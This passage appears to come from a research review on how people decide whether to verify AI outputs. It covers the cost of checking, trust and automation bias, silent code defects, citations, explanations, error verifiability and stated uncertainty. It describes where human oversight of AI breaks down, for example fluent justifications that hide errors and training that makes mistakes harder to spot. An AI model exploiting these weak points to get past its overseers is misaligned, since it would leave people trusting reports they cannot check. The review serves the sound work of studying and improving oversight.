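Even a simple check could take a lot of work. Some links led to the wrong page, and searching a paper for a phrase failed when the AI had reworded it. One participant had to open a paper with a relevant title to find that it didn't address the question at all. People therefore don't always know how much work a check will take when they decide whether to start it.

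The study had 16 participants, so it can suggest reasons for skipping a check but not how common each reason is. It probably also misses many skipped checks, because people who accept a claim without thinking about it have nothing to say aloud.

Some users report the opposite habit. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* was more likely to verify an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge. Several others didn't check simple facts, which are usually quick to look up, because little depended on them. These accounts may still be compatible with people checking claims less when checking is harder, since a claim that is hard to judge from memory can be easy, and sensible, to look up. We can learn little from these accounts about claims like "no other explanation fits the data", which are hard to judge from memory or by looking them up.

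People can also respond to the effort of checking by using AI less. Some users interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) had cut back on using the tool even for tasks it could do, because checking and repairing its output took too much work. A study of only the AI outputs people receive would not capture this response, which may be one of the more sensible ones.

### How professional fact-checkers choose

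Professional fact-checkers have more skill and motivation than most volunteers, but they also skip claims they can't check. Cazzamatta (2025), in *The truth game*, interviewed 40 fact-checkers and analysed 3,154 articles from more than 20 organisations in eight countries. Fact-checkers normally wrote about a claim only if evidence could in principle settle it, the necessary evidence and resources were available, and the claim had spread widely enough that a correction wouldn't just give it more publicity.

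These tests make sense for an organisation that publishes verdicts, since an article that reaches no conclusion may not help readers much. Fact-checkers also consider how much a claim matters. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, gives priority to claims that reach many people, come from prominent figures or could do serious harm. Ease still plays some part. Its staff have seen well over 50 instances of people confusing the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, and each new correction is fairly simple because they have already done the research.

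Software that finds claims to check can include the same preference. In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2024) designed a tool that ranks social media posts for fact-checkers, who can give more weight to posts that are verifiable, likely to be false, likely to be harmful or of public interest. The models behind these four ratings were right about 70–75% of the time. A fact-checker who gives more weight to verifiability will see fewer of the claims that the model rates as hard to check, and some of those ratings will be wrong.

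Published fact-checks are therefore a poor guide to how often claims in general are false. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) notes that fact-checkers don't examine a random sample of claims and don't publish the result of every investigation. If fact-checkers examined the asthma report, they might well correct a misquoted study and not mention the claim that nothing else explains the fall in admissions, but the omission wouldn't mean they accepted that claim.

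### Experiments on the cost of checking

None of the studies above isolates the effect of difficulty on checking. To do so, researchers could, for example, give two groups of officials the same asthma report containing errors, but link each citation to its full text for only one group. If that group checked more citations, the easier access would be the reason.

The closest evidence suggests that harder-to-check claims get less checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes participants who engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also warns that nearly all of its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long periods. Those agents' code may be harder to review because it can contain silent defects, which are errors that no failed test or warning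 reveals.

Other recent work suggests that effort isn't the only thing that affects what people check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could click links or search the web while making decisions with an AI model's help. In the baseline condition, they didn't check wrong answers significantly more or less than right ones. With one way of displaying the model's uncertainty, they clicked links for 20% of the wrong answers and 12% of the right ones. The experiment didn't vary how much effort a check took, so it can't show how much effort matters, but it suggests that people who can check may still need help seeing which answers are worth checking.

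A simulation gives a more directly contrary result. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who are influenced by whether others use AI output without verifying it. Making verification easier didn't by itself reduce the losses from overreliance, because the social pressure to skip it remained. Making other people's verification visible worked much better. The simulated people follow rules that the model's designers chose, so the result is a reason to test easier checks in real workplaces but only weak evidence that they would fail there.

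## How trust in the source changes checking

Before checking a claim, an overseer has to guess how likely it is to be wrong, largely from how reliable the AI system has seemed so far. The more they trust the system, the fewer errors they expect and the less worthwhile each check seems.

In the earlier example, accepting a true claim gains 200 and accepting a false one loses 1,000. Looking up a citation costs 2 and catches 95% of errors, so the official should do it unless the chance of an error is below about 0.2%. If rerunning a calculation costs 40 and catches 90% of errors, it is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 4.4%. An official will rerun a calculation if they think one in ten is wrong, but not if they think one in fifty is. People therefore drop the expensive checks first as their trust grows.

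If a claim would take too many resources to check, trust affects whether the official accepts it or withholds judgment. The official should withhold judgment on the claim that "no other explanation fits the data", because it has a 20% chance of being wrong and accepting it has an expected loss of 40. An official who trusts the system enough to put that chance at 10% will accept the claim and expect to gain 80.

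Misplaced trust can also be hard to discover. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and a check catches 90% of errors. Someone who checks 50 of 100 outputs has less than a 1% chance of finding no errors, but someone who checks only 5 has a 62% chance. If they find none, they may count all 100 outputs as successes and check even less. An error they missed can still change their mind if it causes obvious trouble, but not if it goes unnoticed. Distrust is easier to correct as long as the person keeps checking, because they see each time the AI turns out to be right.

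### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers who study how people work with machines noticed automation complacency long before chatbots. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) gives the usual definition, in which a person monitors an automated system less often than they should and performance suffers as a result. This definition needs some standard for how much monitoring is enough, because watching a reliable machine less closely isn't complacent in itself. Complacency is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they noticed fewer than people doing the task by hand.

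The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role. Operators become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. In automation bias, people follow a decision aid instead of weighing the evidence themselves, so they act on bad advice or miss problems that the aid didn't flag. Neither training nor instructions prevent this. A busy overseer may therefore stop checking without much thought about whether the system is reliable enough to trust.

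Newer studies of AI can separate some of these influences. Researchers can record which pages people open before accepting an answer, change the chatbot's manner but not its facts, or attribute the same judgement to either a colleague or an algorithm.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot was right on three, chosen at random for each participant, and wrong on the other three. The questions were factual but easy to get wrong. One was which country has the most forest per person, and the chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, a French territory and not a country. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they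 visited.

Most participants either always checked or never did. Eighty-two opened at least one ordinary website, meaning one that wasn't a chatbot or an AI summary, for every question. Another 63 never opened one, and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Neither the question nor whether the chatbot answered it correctly made a measurable difference. Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor. The odds of opening an ordinary website were over 90% lower for each standard deviation increase in trust. People with more trust were also more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message, so some of them may have checked an answer by asking the system that gave it.

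Participants opened ordinary websites more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. This fits the cost-benefit account, since the chatbot would seem more likely to get such a question wrong.

Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes drive checking more than the properties of an answer do. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so those who had checked might have trusted the chatbot less because they had just discovered it was often wrong. The six questions were also very similar. All could be looked up, little depended on the answers, and each came with the same search button. The study therefore doesn't show that an official would treat a citation and a causal judgement alike. Most people who started the survey also gave up when asked to install the extension, and those who stayed may be unusual.

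The experiment also shows what made participants choose the chatbot's answer. In the following table, an odds ratio above 1 means they were more likely to choose it. Each ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation, except the one for the warm style.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Feeling familiar with the topic | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Thinking the question is hard for the chatbot | 0.2 | 0.2 |
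| Warm style | 1.9 (not significant) | 2.1 |

Each factor pushed people in the same direction whether the chatbot was right or wrong, so none helped them tell good answers from bad ones. More trusting people did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and trust had no clear effect on overall accuracy.

Visiting more ordinary websites wasn't associated with higher accuracy either. The study's design may partly explain this, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the most common misleading one in search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm it. People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate overall. But each person did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the tools may not be the reason.

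In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) showed 1,417 people in Germany AI search answers about the 2024 European elections and varied several features of them. An answer's accuracy and topic affected the choice to verify it more than disclaimers or cited sources did. Participants were also more likely to verify an answer they already doubted. The two results are compatible if people differ a lot in how readily they check but each of them checks more when something looks wrong. However, the study measured what people intended to verify, and intentions may depend more on the answer than behaviour does.

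### Teachers and the harsh grade

Trust in the source can matter even when the work of checking has already been done. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with five answers, each already marked as correct or incorrect. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, but the fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the others read that an algorithm had. All of them then gave their own grade.

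When the original grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50 points). *AI blind spot* (2026), a summary from Monash Business School, describes teachers as less likely to correct the AI's grade. The experiment measured how far their final grades were from the fair one, so it's more accurate to say that they corrected the AI's grade less fully.

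The label was only a small part of the problem. The original grade was three points too low, and teachers left almost half of that error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had given the grade.

The label made no significant difference for lenient grades, but the estimate was imprecise, and its confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found that the AI label increased the error more for harsh grades than for lenient ones.

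It isn't clear why harshness would matter. Megalokonomou suggests that people see a strict AI as competent, and in the paper's statistical analysis, the algorithm's perceived ability accounts for most of the effect. But teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so the ratings may have been partly a way to justify it.

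The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues caution that some of these differences between groups could be due to chance. If they are real, choosing reviewers for their confidence with technology could make oversight worse.

The teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1 on a scale from −5 to +5, so people can express doubts about a system and still defer to it. Unlike a teacher marking real work, these teachers had a list showing which answers were correct. That makes the result more worrying in one way, since the error was easy to see, but it is weak evidence about grading where the right mark is uncertain.

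### Warm and conversational chatbots

A chatbot's manner can change how people treat its answers even when its reliability stays the same. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a warm chatbot, whose answers had the same content as the neutral ones but added emojis, a cheerful opening and a friendly offer of more help. Warmth had no clear effect on whether people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth swayed people who were unsure because their sources conflicted. The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large, so a warm style may simply make people more inclined to agree.

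In *Chat but Verify*, a Pennsylvania State University study, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted a question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar argue that the conversational style suppresses a common assumption that machines are mechanical and lack human judgement.

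The researchers also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some participants had no means to do so, some saw a warning icon, some had to click a verification button to continue, and some could choose whether to click it. Nearly half of those with the choice clicked, according to the university's account, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). Only people who clicked became more sceptical, and those who did so voluntarily may have had more doubts to begin with. Every answer was false, so it's unclear whether the button helps people tell true claims from false ones or just makes them doubt everything.

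Other evidence suggests that people don't believe a claim just because it comes from a chatbot. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (2026) compared the same kinds of claims in those three formats. Participants didn't find claims more credible overall in the chatbot format, and they still rated true claims as more credible than false ones. The experiments on warmth and conversation compared chatbots with each other, so their findings could be consistent with this one.

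### What people say makes them check

The Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed regular chatbot users in the United States and India for *Where Information Comes From*. Interviewees said they tended to check an answer if it contradicted their assumptions or if a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, some confirmed information about their legal rights with a government source or a law firm. One said they relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about.

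In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of respondents claimed to verify everything, 51% to verify selectively and 11% never to verify. A quarter of respondents said they decided according to the possible consequences, and some went by gut feeling.

These self-reports don't always match what people do. Some respondents who claimed to verify everything also admitted relying on AI summaries uncritically. People can also check more than they report. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided what to trust, only 33 described always checking, though 82 had opened an ordinary website for every question. Interviews can also miss checks that people skipped without thinking, as in the think-aloud study of researchers. One person interviewed for *When the source is a bot* (2026) "simply trusted" a chatbot and had never considered opening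 its sources.

It makes sense for overseers to check more when the stakes are high, but checking outputs that contradict their beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. A respiratory specialist may be right to doubt an answer that conflicts with years of experience. But an official who championed new buses will probably accept an AI's claim that "no other explanation fits the data" without checking it, if the claim favors the buses.

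In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants who felt more familiar with a topic agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers. Expertise can help people notice errors, but merely feeling familiar with a topic may make a plausible mistake look right.

Discovering an error doesn't always reduce trust. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but this hadn't stopped them from using one. In the *Calibrated Trust* survey, 49% of respondents said hallucinations had not changed their trust, and 31% reported a large loss. Some of them seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. Someone who already expected occasional errors can reasonably keep the same level of trust.

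### The cost of too little trust

People can also trust AI too little. *Why we believe chatbots* (2026) treats excessive trust and withheld trust as two ways of misjudging a system. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave good predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own information although the two overlapped. The teachers, by contrast, deferred too much to a harsh AI grade, so professional expertise doesn't lead to a single predictable mistake.

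*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, possibly because they expect a machine to be perfect and overreact when it makes a mistake. Some distrust is still sensible, because earlier research suggests that automation less than roughly 70–75% reliable can be worse than no help.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its answers, both right and wrong. Yazan and colleagues consider checking everything out of distrust to be underreliance. But if the person then accepts the right answers, the only loss is the time spent checking. The chatbot was wrong half the time, so checking every answer was a good policy.

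That error rate was artificial. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that AI models had answered badly, but newer models got most of them right, so they had to write most of the questions themselves. Checking every answer from a far more reliable chatbot could take more time than it saves. Someone who stops using AI also won't find out when it improves.

### When to trust without checking

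An overseer can reasonably accept a claim unchecked if errors are rare enough, as with a calculation that has a 2% chance of being wrong. However, the overseer needs some evidence for the 2% figure, which fluent writing or a friendly manner doesn't provide.

The best evidence is a record of checks on similar claims. Suppose the official wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of claims of a certain kind are wrong. If a check catches a fraction *d* of errors, the number of checks in a row that must find no error is

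ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.05*d*)

rounded up. For citations, where *d* is 95%, this is 62 checks, at a total cost of 124. For claims like "no other explanation fits the data", where *d* is 40%, it is 149 checks. At 800 each, they would cost 119,200.

Few overseers will build up a record like that for hard claims. The record for easy claims is a tempting but weak substitute, because looking up a citation and ruling out every other explanation are different tasks, and an AI system can be good at one and bad at the other. Accurate citations might be some sign of good reasoning, but if all 20 citations in the asthma report are right, the official has a reason to trust the next citation and only weak evidence about the five hard claims.

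Overseers don't have to do all this checking themselves. Someone without medical training can reasonably rely on an independent test of a diagnostic system, provided the test used similar patients and checked the diagnoses against reliable outcomes. The test must also cover the version they are using, and a developer may update a model without changing its name. Checking a few claims at random, including ones that look fine, helps an overseer notice when old test results no longer apply.

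## Signals in the output that prompt or discourage a check

Overseers start with an estimate of how often a system is wrong, based on how much they trust it. They usually can't see directly whether a claim in an output is true, so they may adjust that estimate using signals they can see, such as a citation, an explanation, a statement of confidence, a passing test or polished writing.

A signal in an output helps people judge whether the output is right only if it appears at different rates on right and wrong outputs. If every AI answer comes with citations, the citations don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. A signal may still change how much people check, and the change can be far larger than the information justifies.

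### Passing tests and silent defects

Software tests are a fairly informative signal. Suppose 10% of the programs an AI agent writes contain a defect, and the tests pass every correct program and half of the defective ones. Out of 1,000 programs, 900 correct ones and 50 defective ones pass, so a program that passes has a 5.3% chance of being defective, about half the original risk. Running the same tests again won't find the remaining defects. In the earlier example, rerunning a calculation was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 4.4%. If the same threshold applies here, a reviewer should still check the program, but with a different method.

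A visible defect in code makes a test fail or triggers a warning, while a silent defect does neither. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) studied how 36 people with at least basic Python skills handled both kinds. Each participant completed six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with an AI agent that wrote the code. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect on another and a visible defect on the third. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, or question the agent. They couldn't move on until the built-in tests passed, but were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functionality.

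One task was to total each member's approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues don't give a rate for visible defects. Comparing the two rates wouldn't be fair anyway, because participants had to deal with a failed test before they could continue but could finish a task without noticing a silent defect.

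Participants were usually confident even when they missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks with a missed defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.3 when they fixed the defect and 4.1 when they missed it.

Few of them had skipped checking altogether. The following table shows how the 43 missed defects got through.

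| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the built-in tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In two thirds of these cases, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. When participants did produce evidence that could expose the defect, they fixed it 26 times out of 35. The hardest part therefore seems to have been thinking of the right test. A generic check takes some effort and may feel like diligence, but it has almost no chance of catching a defect like this. One participant said that after running the test cases and the built-in tests, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was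 correct."

Participants detected errors far more often in some tasks than in others, but their confidence barely changed. Nine of 12 fixed the refund error, and average confidence on that task was 4.5. Only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, although participants spent longer on it (an average of 8.7 minutes versus 6.1), and average confidence was still 4.1. More skilled programmers caught more silent defects, but less experienced ones weren't correspondingly less confident.

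Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough, on average, on the one they caught. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough, so this doesn't prove that the rating would predict a miss in advance. Activity logs could mislead a manager. Participants weren't typing 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% of the time on tasks where they missed it, probably because reading and thinking don't involve the keyboard.

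### After a visible failure

Participants did better in the second round, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed. The rate of extra checks stayed at about 91%, but participants recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31% in the first round. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap. Practice may have helped as well. Outside an experiment, few reviewers get prompt feedback about the silent defects they missed, so the first-round figure may be closer to ordinary work.

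A visible failure might also put people on guard. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may make people relax again. However, those 11 tasks came from just six participants, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. Overall, participants caught around 40% of silent defects, whether these came before or after the round's visible failure.

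If obvious failures sharpen overseers' attention only briefly, overseers of reliable systems are more likely to miss hidden defects. They would rarely see an obvious failure, so most hidden defects would appear after a run of successes, when their attention had faded.

### Citations and disclaimers

A citation should encourage checking, since it makes checking easier by telling the reader where to look. But it can also reassure the reader enough that they don't check.

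The reassurance a citation gives is justified only if the source is reliable and supports the claim. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) measures these separately, and its audit of four assistants on 100 claims about misinformation-prone topics found differences between the assistants. An assistant can cite an article from a reputable journal for a claim the article never makes. The academics observed by Visani Scozzi and colleagues encountered AI answers that were unfaithful to the sources they cited.

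In Knor and colleagues' experiment on election answers (*Computers in Human Behavior Reports*), neither citations nor disclaimers encouraging verification made participants significantly more likely to choose to verify, compared with answers that had neither. Highly credible sources made participants less likely to verify, regardless of how much they trusted those sources.

Checking less when the source is good can be sensible if good sources usually accompany accurate answers. In this experiment, though, the researchers varied accuracy and sources separately, so a credible source wasn't evidence of a correct answer. Knor and colleagues warn that cues meant to encourage verification may reduce scrutiny instead. It isn't surprising that disclaimers brought no gain, because a warning on every answer doesn't help people choose which answers to check.

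People may not look further than a source's name. According to Technion's *Who says that's true?*, chatbot users often settled for a familiar website name instead of asking who was behind the information. All of them talked with the chatbot, but almost none asked it for evidence or why it had chosen those sources.

Even the look of evidence can reassure people. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues withheld the names of the sources behind each document. Some participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its format and language, and most often from whether it contained statistics. A precise number can be as wrong as a vague statement, so the decimal point alone is no reason for an official reading the asthma report to trust "admissions fell by 11.4%" more than "admissions fell".

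### Explanations

An explanation can help readers check an answer if it contains something they can test, such as a step in a calculation or a quotation from a document. If it only argues for the answer, it may persuade readers just as well when the answer is wrong.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant passages, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer without the article.

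| | Full article | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last two rows are estimates based on the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy can be misleading. People who saw explanations missed more than half of the errors, yet overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, because most answers were right and these people accepted nearly all of the right ones.

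The difference matters when accepting an error causes a large loss. With the earlier gain of 200 for accepting a right answer and loss of 1,000 for accepting a wrong one, and before counting the time spent, a person would gain an average of about 48 per answer with the full article and 60 with the passages, but lose about 41 with the explanation.

The explanations had their strongest effect on lists and summaries, which were harder to judge than a location or the name of a technology. Participants who saw explanations also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers. That could reduce later checking, since *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people who trust AI search more spend less time evaluating its results.

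This was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to treat its explanation as an independent check. In fact, the researchers had prompted that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. Participants also couldn't compare the explanation with the article.

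Warren and colleagues found that people were less likely to open all the evidence when an AI system explained its verdict. Their 208 participants saw the system's verdict on a claim and chose either to use it or to do more research. Two evidence documents were one click away on the same page. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document. With one, 55% to 57% did, depending on the type of explanation.

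Participants who saw explanations checked less but weren't clearly more likely to use a wrong verdict. They used 32% or 39% of wrong verdicts, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 36% for those who saw none. One likely reason is that the explanations quoted the documents, so reading an explanation was already a partial check. Some participants also found mistakes this way, and one said they "could spot errors in the AI's logic."

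When an explanation reproduces the relevant evidence, the reader may not need to open the source document, so leaving it unopened is not always a failure of oversight. However, the reader needs the source to find out whether the explanation omits or misstates that evidence.

### Error verifiability

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct from the question and answer alone. A rater then judges the answer with the AI's justification, meaning the reasoning or explanation that accompanies it. The first judgement sorts the answers into four groups:

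- FP: wrong answers that the rater accepted
- TN: wrong answers that the rater rejected
- FN: right answers that the rater rejected
- TP: right answers that the rater accepted

For each group, *v* is the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. Balanced verifiability is the average of the four shares:

*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼(*v*<sub>FP</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TP</sub>)

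A score of 1 means the rater always judges the AI's answers correctly when given the justification, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Someone who accepts everything scores 0.5, however accurate the AI is, because they judge every correct answer correctly but miss every error.

Here is a made-up example with 100 answers and a persuasive justification for each.

| Group | Answers | Judged correctly with the justification |
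|---|---|---|
| FP | 4 | 20% |
| TN | 6 | 50% |
| FN | 10 | 90% |
| TP | 80 | 100% |

The rater judges about 93% of the answers correctly, but *v*<sub>bal</sub> is only 0.65, because the justifications lead the rater to abandon half of their correct rejections and rarely help them find an error they had missed.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates as raters on 40 competition-level maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the justifications helped. AI raters that had to respond immediately improved from 55% to 85% with a justification, and reached the same 85% without one if they could reason first. A justification may therefore add little for someone who can already work through the problem.

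The rest of the results come from AI raters, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of the students. Zhu and colleagues found that training could make a model much more accurate without making its errors easier to detect. Over several stages of training, two small models improved their accuracy on school maths problems by as much as 56 percentage points, while *v*<sub>bal</sub> changed little. In a comparison of seven models, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest *v*<sub>bal</sub> scores, mainly because raters were worse at judging those models' wrong answers.

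Fluent writing may make wrong answers harder to spot. After one of the small models was trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimisation, *v*<sub>FP</sub> on the school maths problems fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes all responses more fluent and so removes clues that an answer is wrong. But the comparison doesn't rule out another explanation, that a better model stops making some of its easier mistakes and the remaining ones may be harder to spot however they are written.

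A more direct test is to rewrite the justification and leave the answer unchanged. Zhu and colleagues did this with answers from three small models. Before the rewriting, *v*<sub>bal</sub> was 0.73 to 0.78 for maths and 0.63 to 0.69 for factual questions. The following table gives the range of changes.

| Rewriting method | Maths | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| More formal, more structured or simpler style | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
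| Compare with other responses and point out disagreements | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Have a stronger AI check each claim and mark the doubtful ones | not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Changing the style of the justification didn't reliably help, and every style made things worse on the school maths problems. The methods that worked added information the original justification lacked. Disagreement between several attempts was a useful warning for maths but not for factual questions, where the raters needed the results of a fact-check.

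Balanced verifiability doesn't measure whether people check an answer. The raters had no sources to open and couldn't withhold judgement. A justification could score badly and still be useful if it made a reader suspicious enough to look the answer up.

### Stated uncertainty

Overseers' work would be much easier if an AI system expressed doubt about its wrong answers and no others. Zhu and colleagues tested how close models come to this by rewriting their least confident answers to sound unsure. They used three measures of confidence, including the model's own rating of its answer. The best policy was usually to hedge all answers or none, and the gain in *v*<sub>bal</sub> was typically below 0.02. If the confidence measures had picked out errors well, hedging only some answers would have been best.

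People react to stated confidence even when it is uninformative. Warren and colleagues showed participants a certainty percentage with each verdict and balanced the claims so that high certainty was as common on wrong verdicts as on right ones. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

The effect also depends on where the uncertainty appears. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang gave eight difficult medical questions to 192 people who didn't work in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, and half of the answers were wrong. The software logged participants' link clicks and web searches.

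One group saw no uncertainty information, and a second saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

| | None | Whole answer | Relations between claims | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link | 56% | no significant change | 32% | no significant change |
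| Searched the web | 34% | no significant change | 25% | no significant change |
| Agreed with the AI | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Answered correctly | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

The relations diagram reduced checking without making people agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that participants used the diagram as a kind of internal check instead of consulting an outside source. The checks they still made were better targeted, with web searches for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. The link clicks described earlier showed a similar pattern. However, the separate click rates for right and wrong answers are too low to fit the overall rate of 32%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than the exact numbers.

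Shading single words red didn't significantly change checking, but it increased agreement with the AI, with no sign that the increase was limited to correct answers. Some participants used the red words as a guide to what needed checking, while others found them distracting. Agreement may have risen because an answer with only a few red words looks as though someone has already inspected the rest.

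None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The scores may have been poor, since the researchers chose not to correct the model's overconfidence. The questions were also hard enough that looking things up didn't always help. One participant reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail. The scores for whole answers and relations came from asking the model how uncertain it was, while the word scores came from the probability it assigned to each word. A word can be improbable because the model could have phrased the same fact in several ways, which has little to do with whether the fact is true. The diagram also reorganised the answer into arguments for and against, which may have reduced checking even without scores. The experiment therefore shows that a detailed display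 can discourage people from opening sources, but not that detail alone was the cause.

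## What people do with claims they cannot check

Overseers often cannot tell whether a claim is true because the evidence is missing, the subject is beyond their expertise, or a check is inconclusive. They can then withhold judgment, accept the claim, or discount it (use it but give it less weight). An official who discounts the claim that "no other explanation fits the data" might fund the new buses for one more year instead of ten.

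The harm from skipping a check depends on whether people accept the unchecked claim or withhold judgment on it. Suppose an AI system makes 100 hard claims, 20 of them false, and an official checks 10 at random. About 18 false claims will be among the 90 left over. If the official accepts all 90, those 18 get through, while withholding judgment on all 90 prevents that damage but leaves about 72 true claims unused.

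Studies of effort, such as the one on Community Notes, measure whether people check claims. People who check diligently can still accept the wrong claims, and the following experiments measure what people accept.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested one of the simplest forms of scalable oversight, in which people chat with an unreliable AI model and then answer a question. On multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, people scored 57% on their own and 75% with the model's help. The model alone scored between 57% and 66%, depending on the prompt. Participants described cross-examining the model, for example by resetting the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer again.

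The result was encouraging because people working with the model did better than either did alone. But there were only four participants per task, and their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, a larger increase than in their accuracy. Bowman and colleagues also saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to check them.

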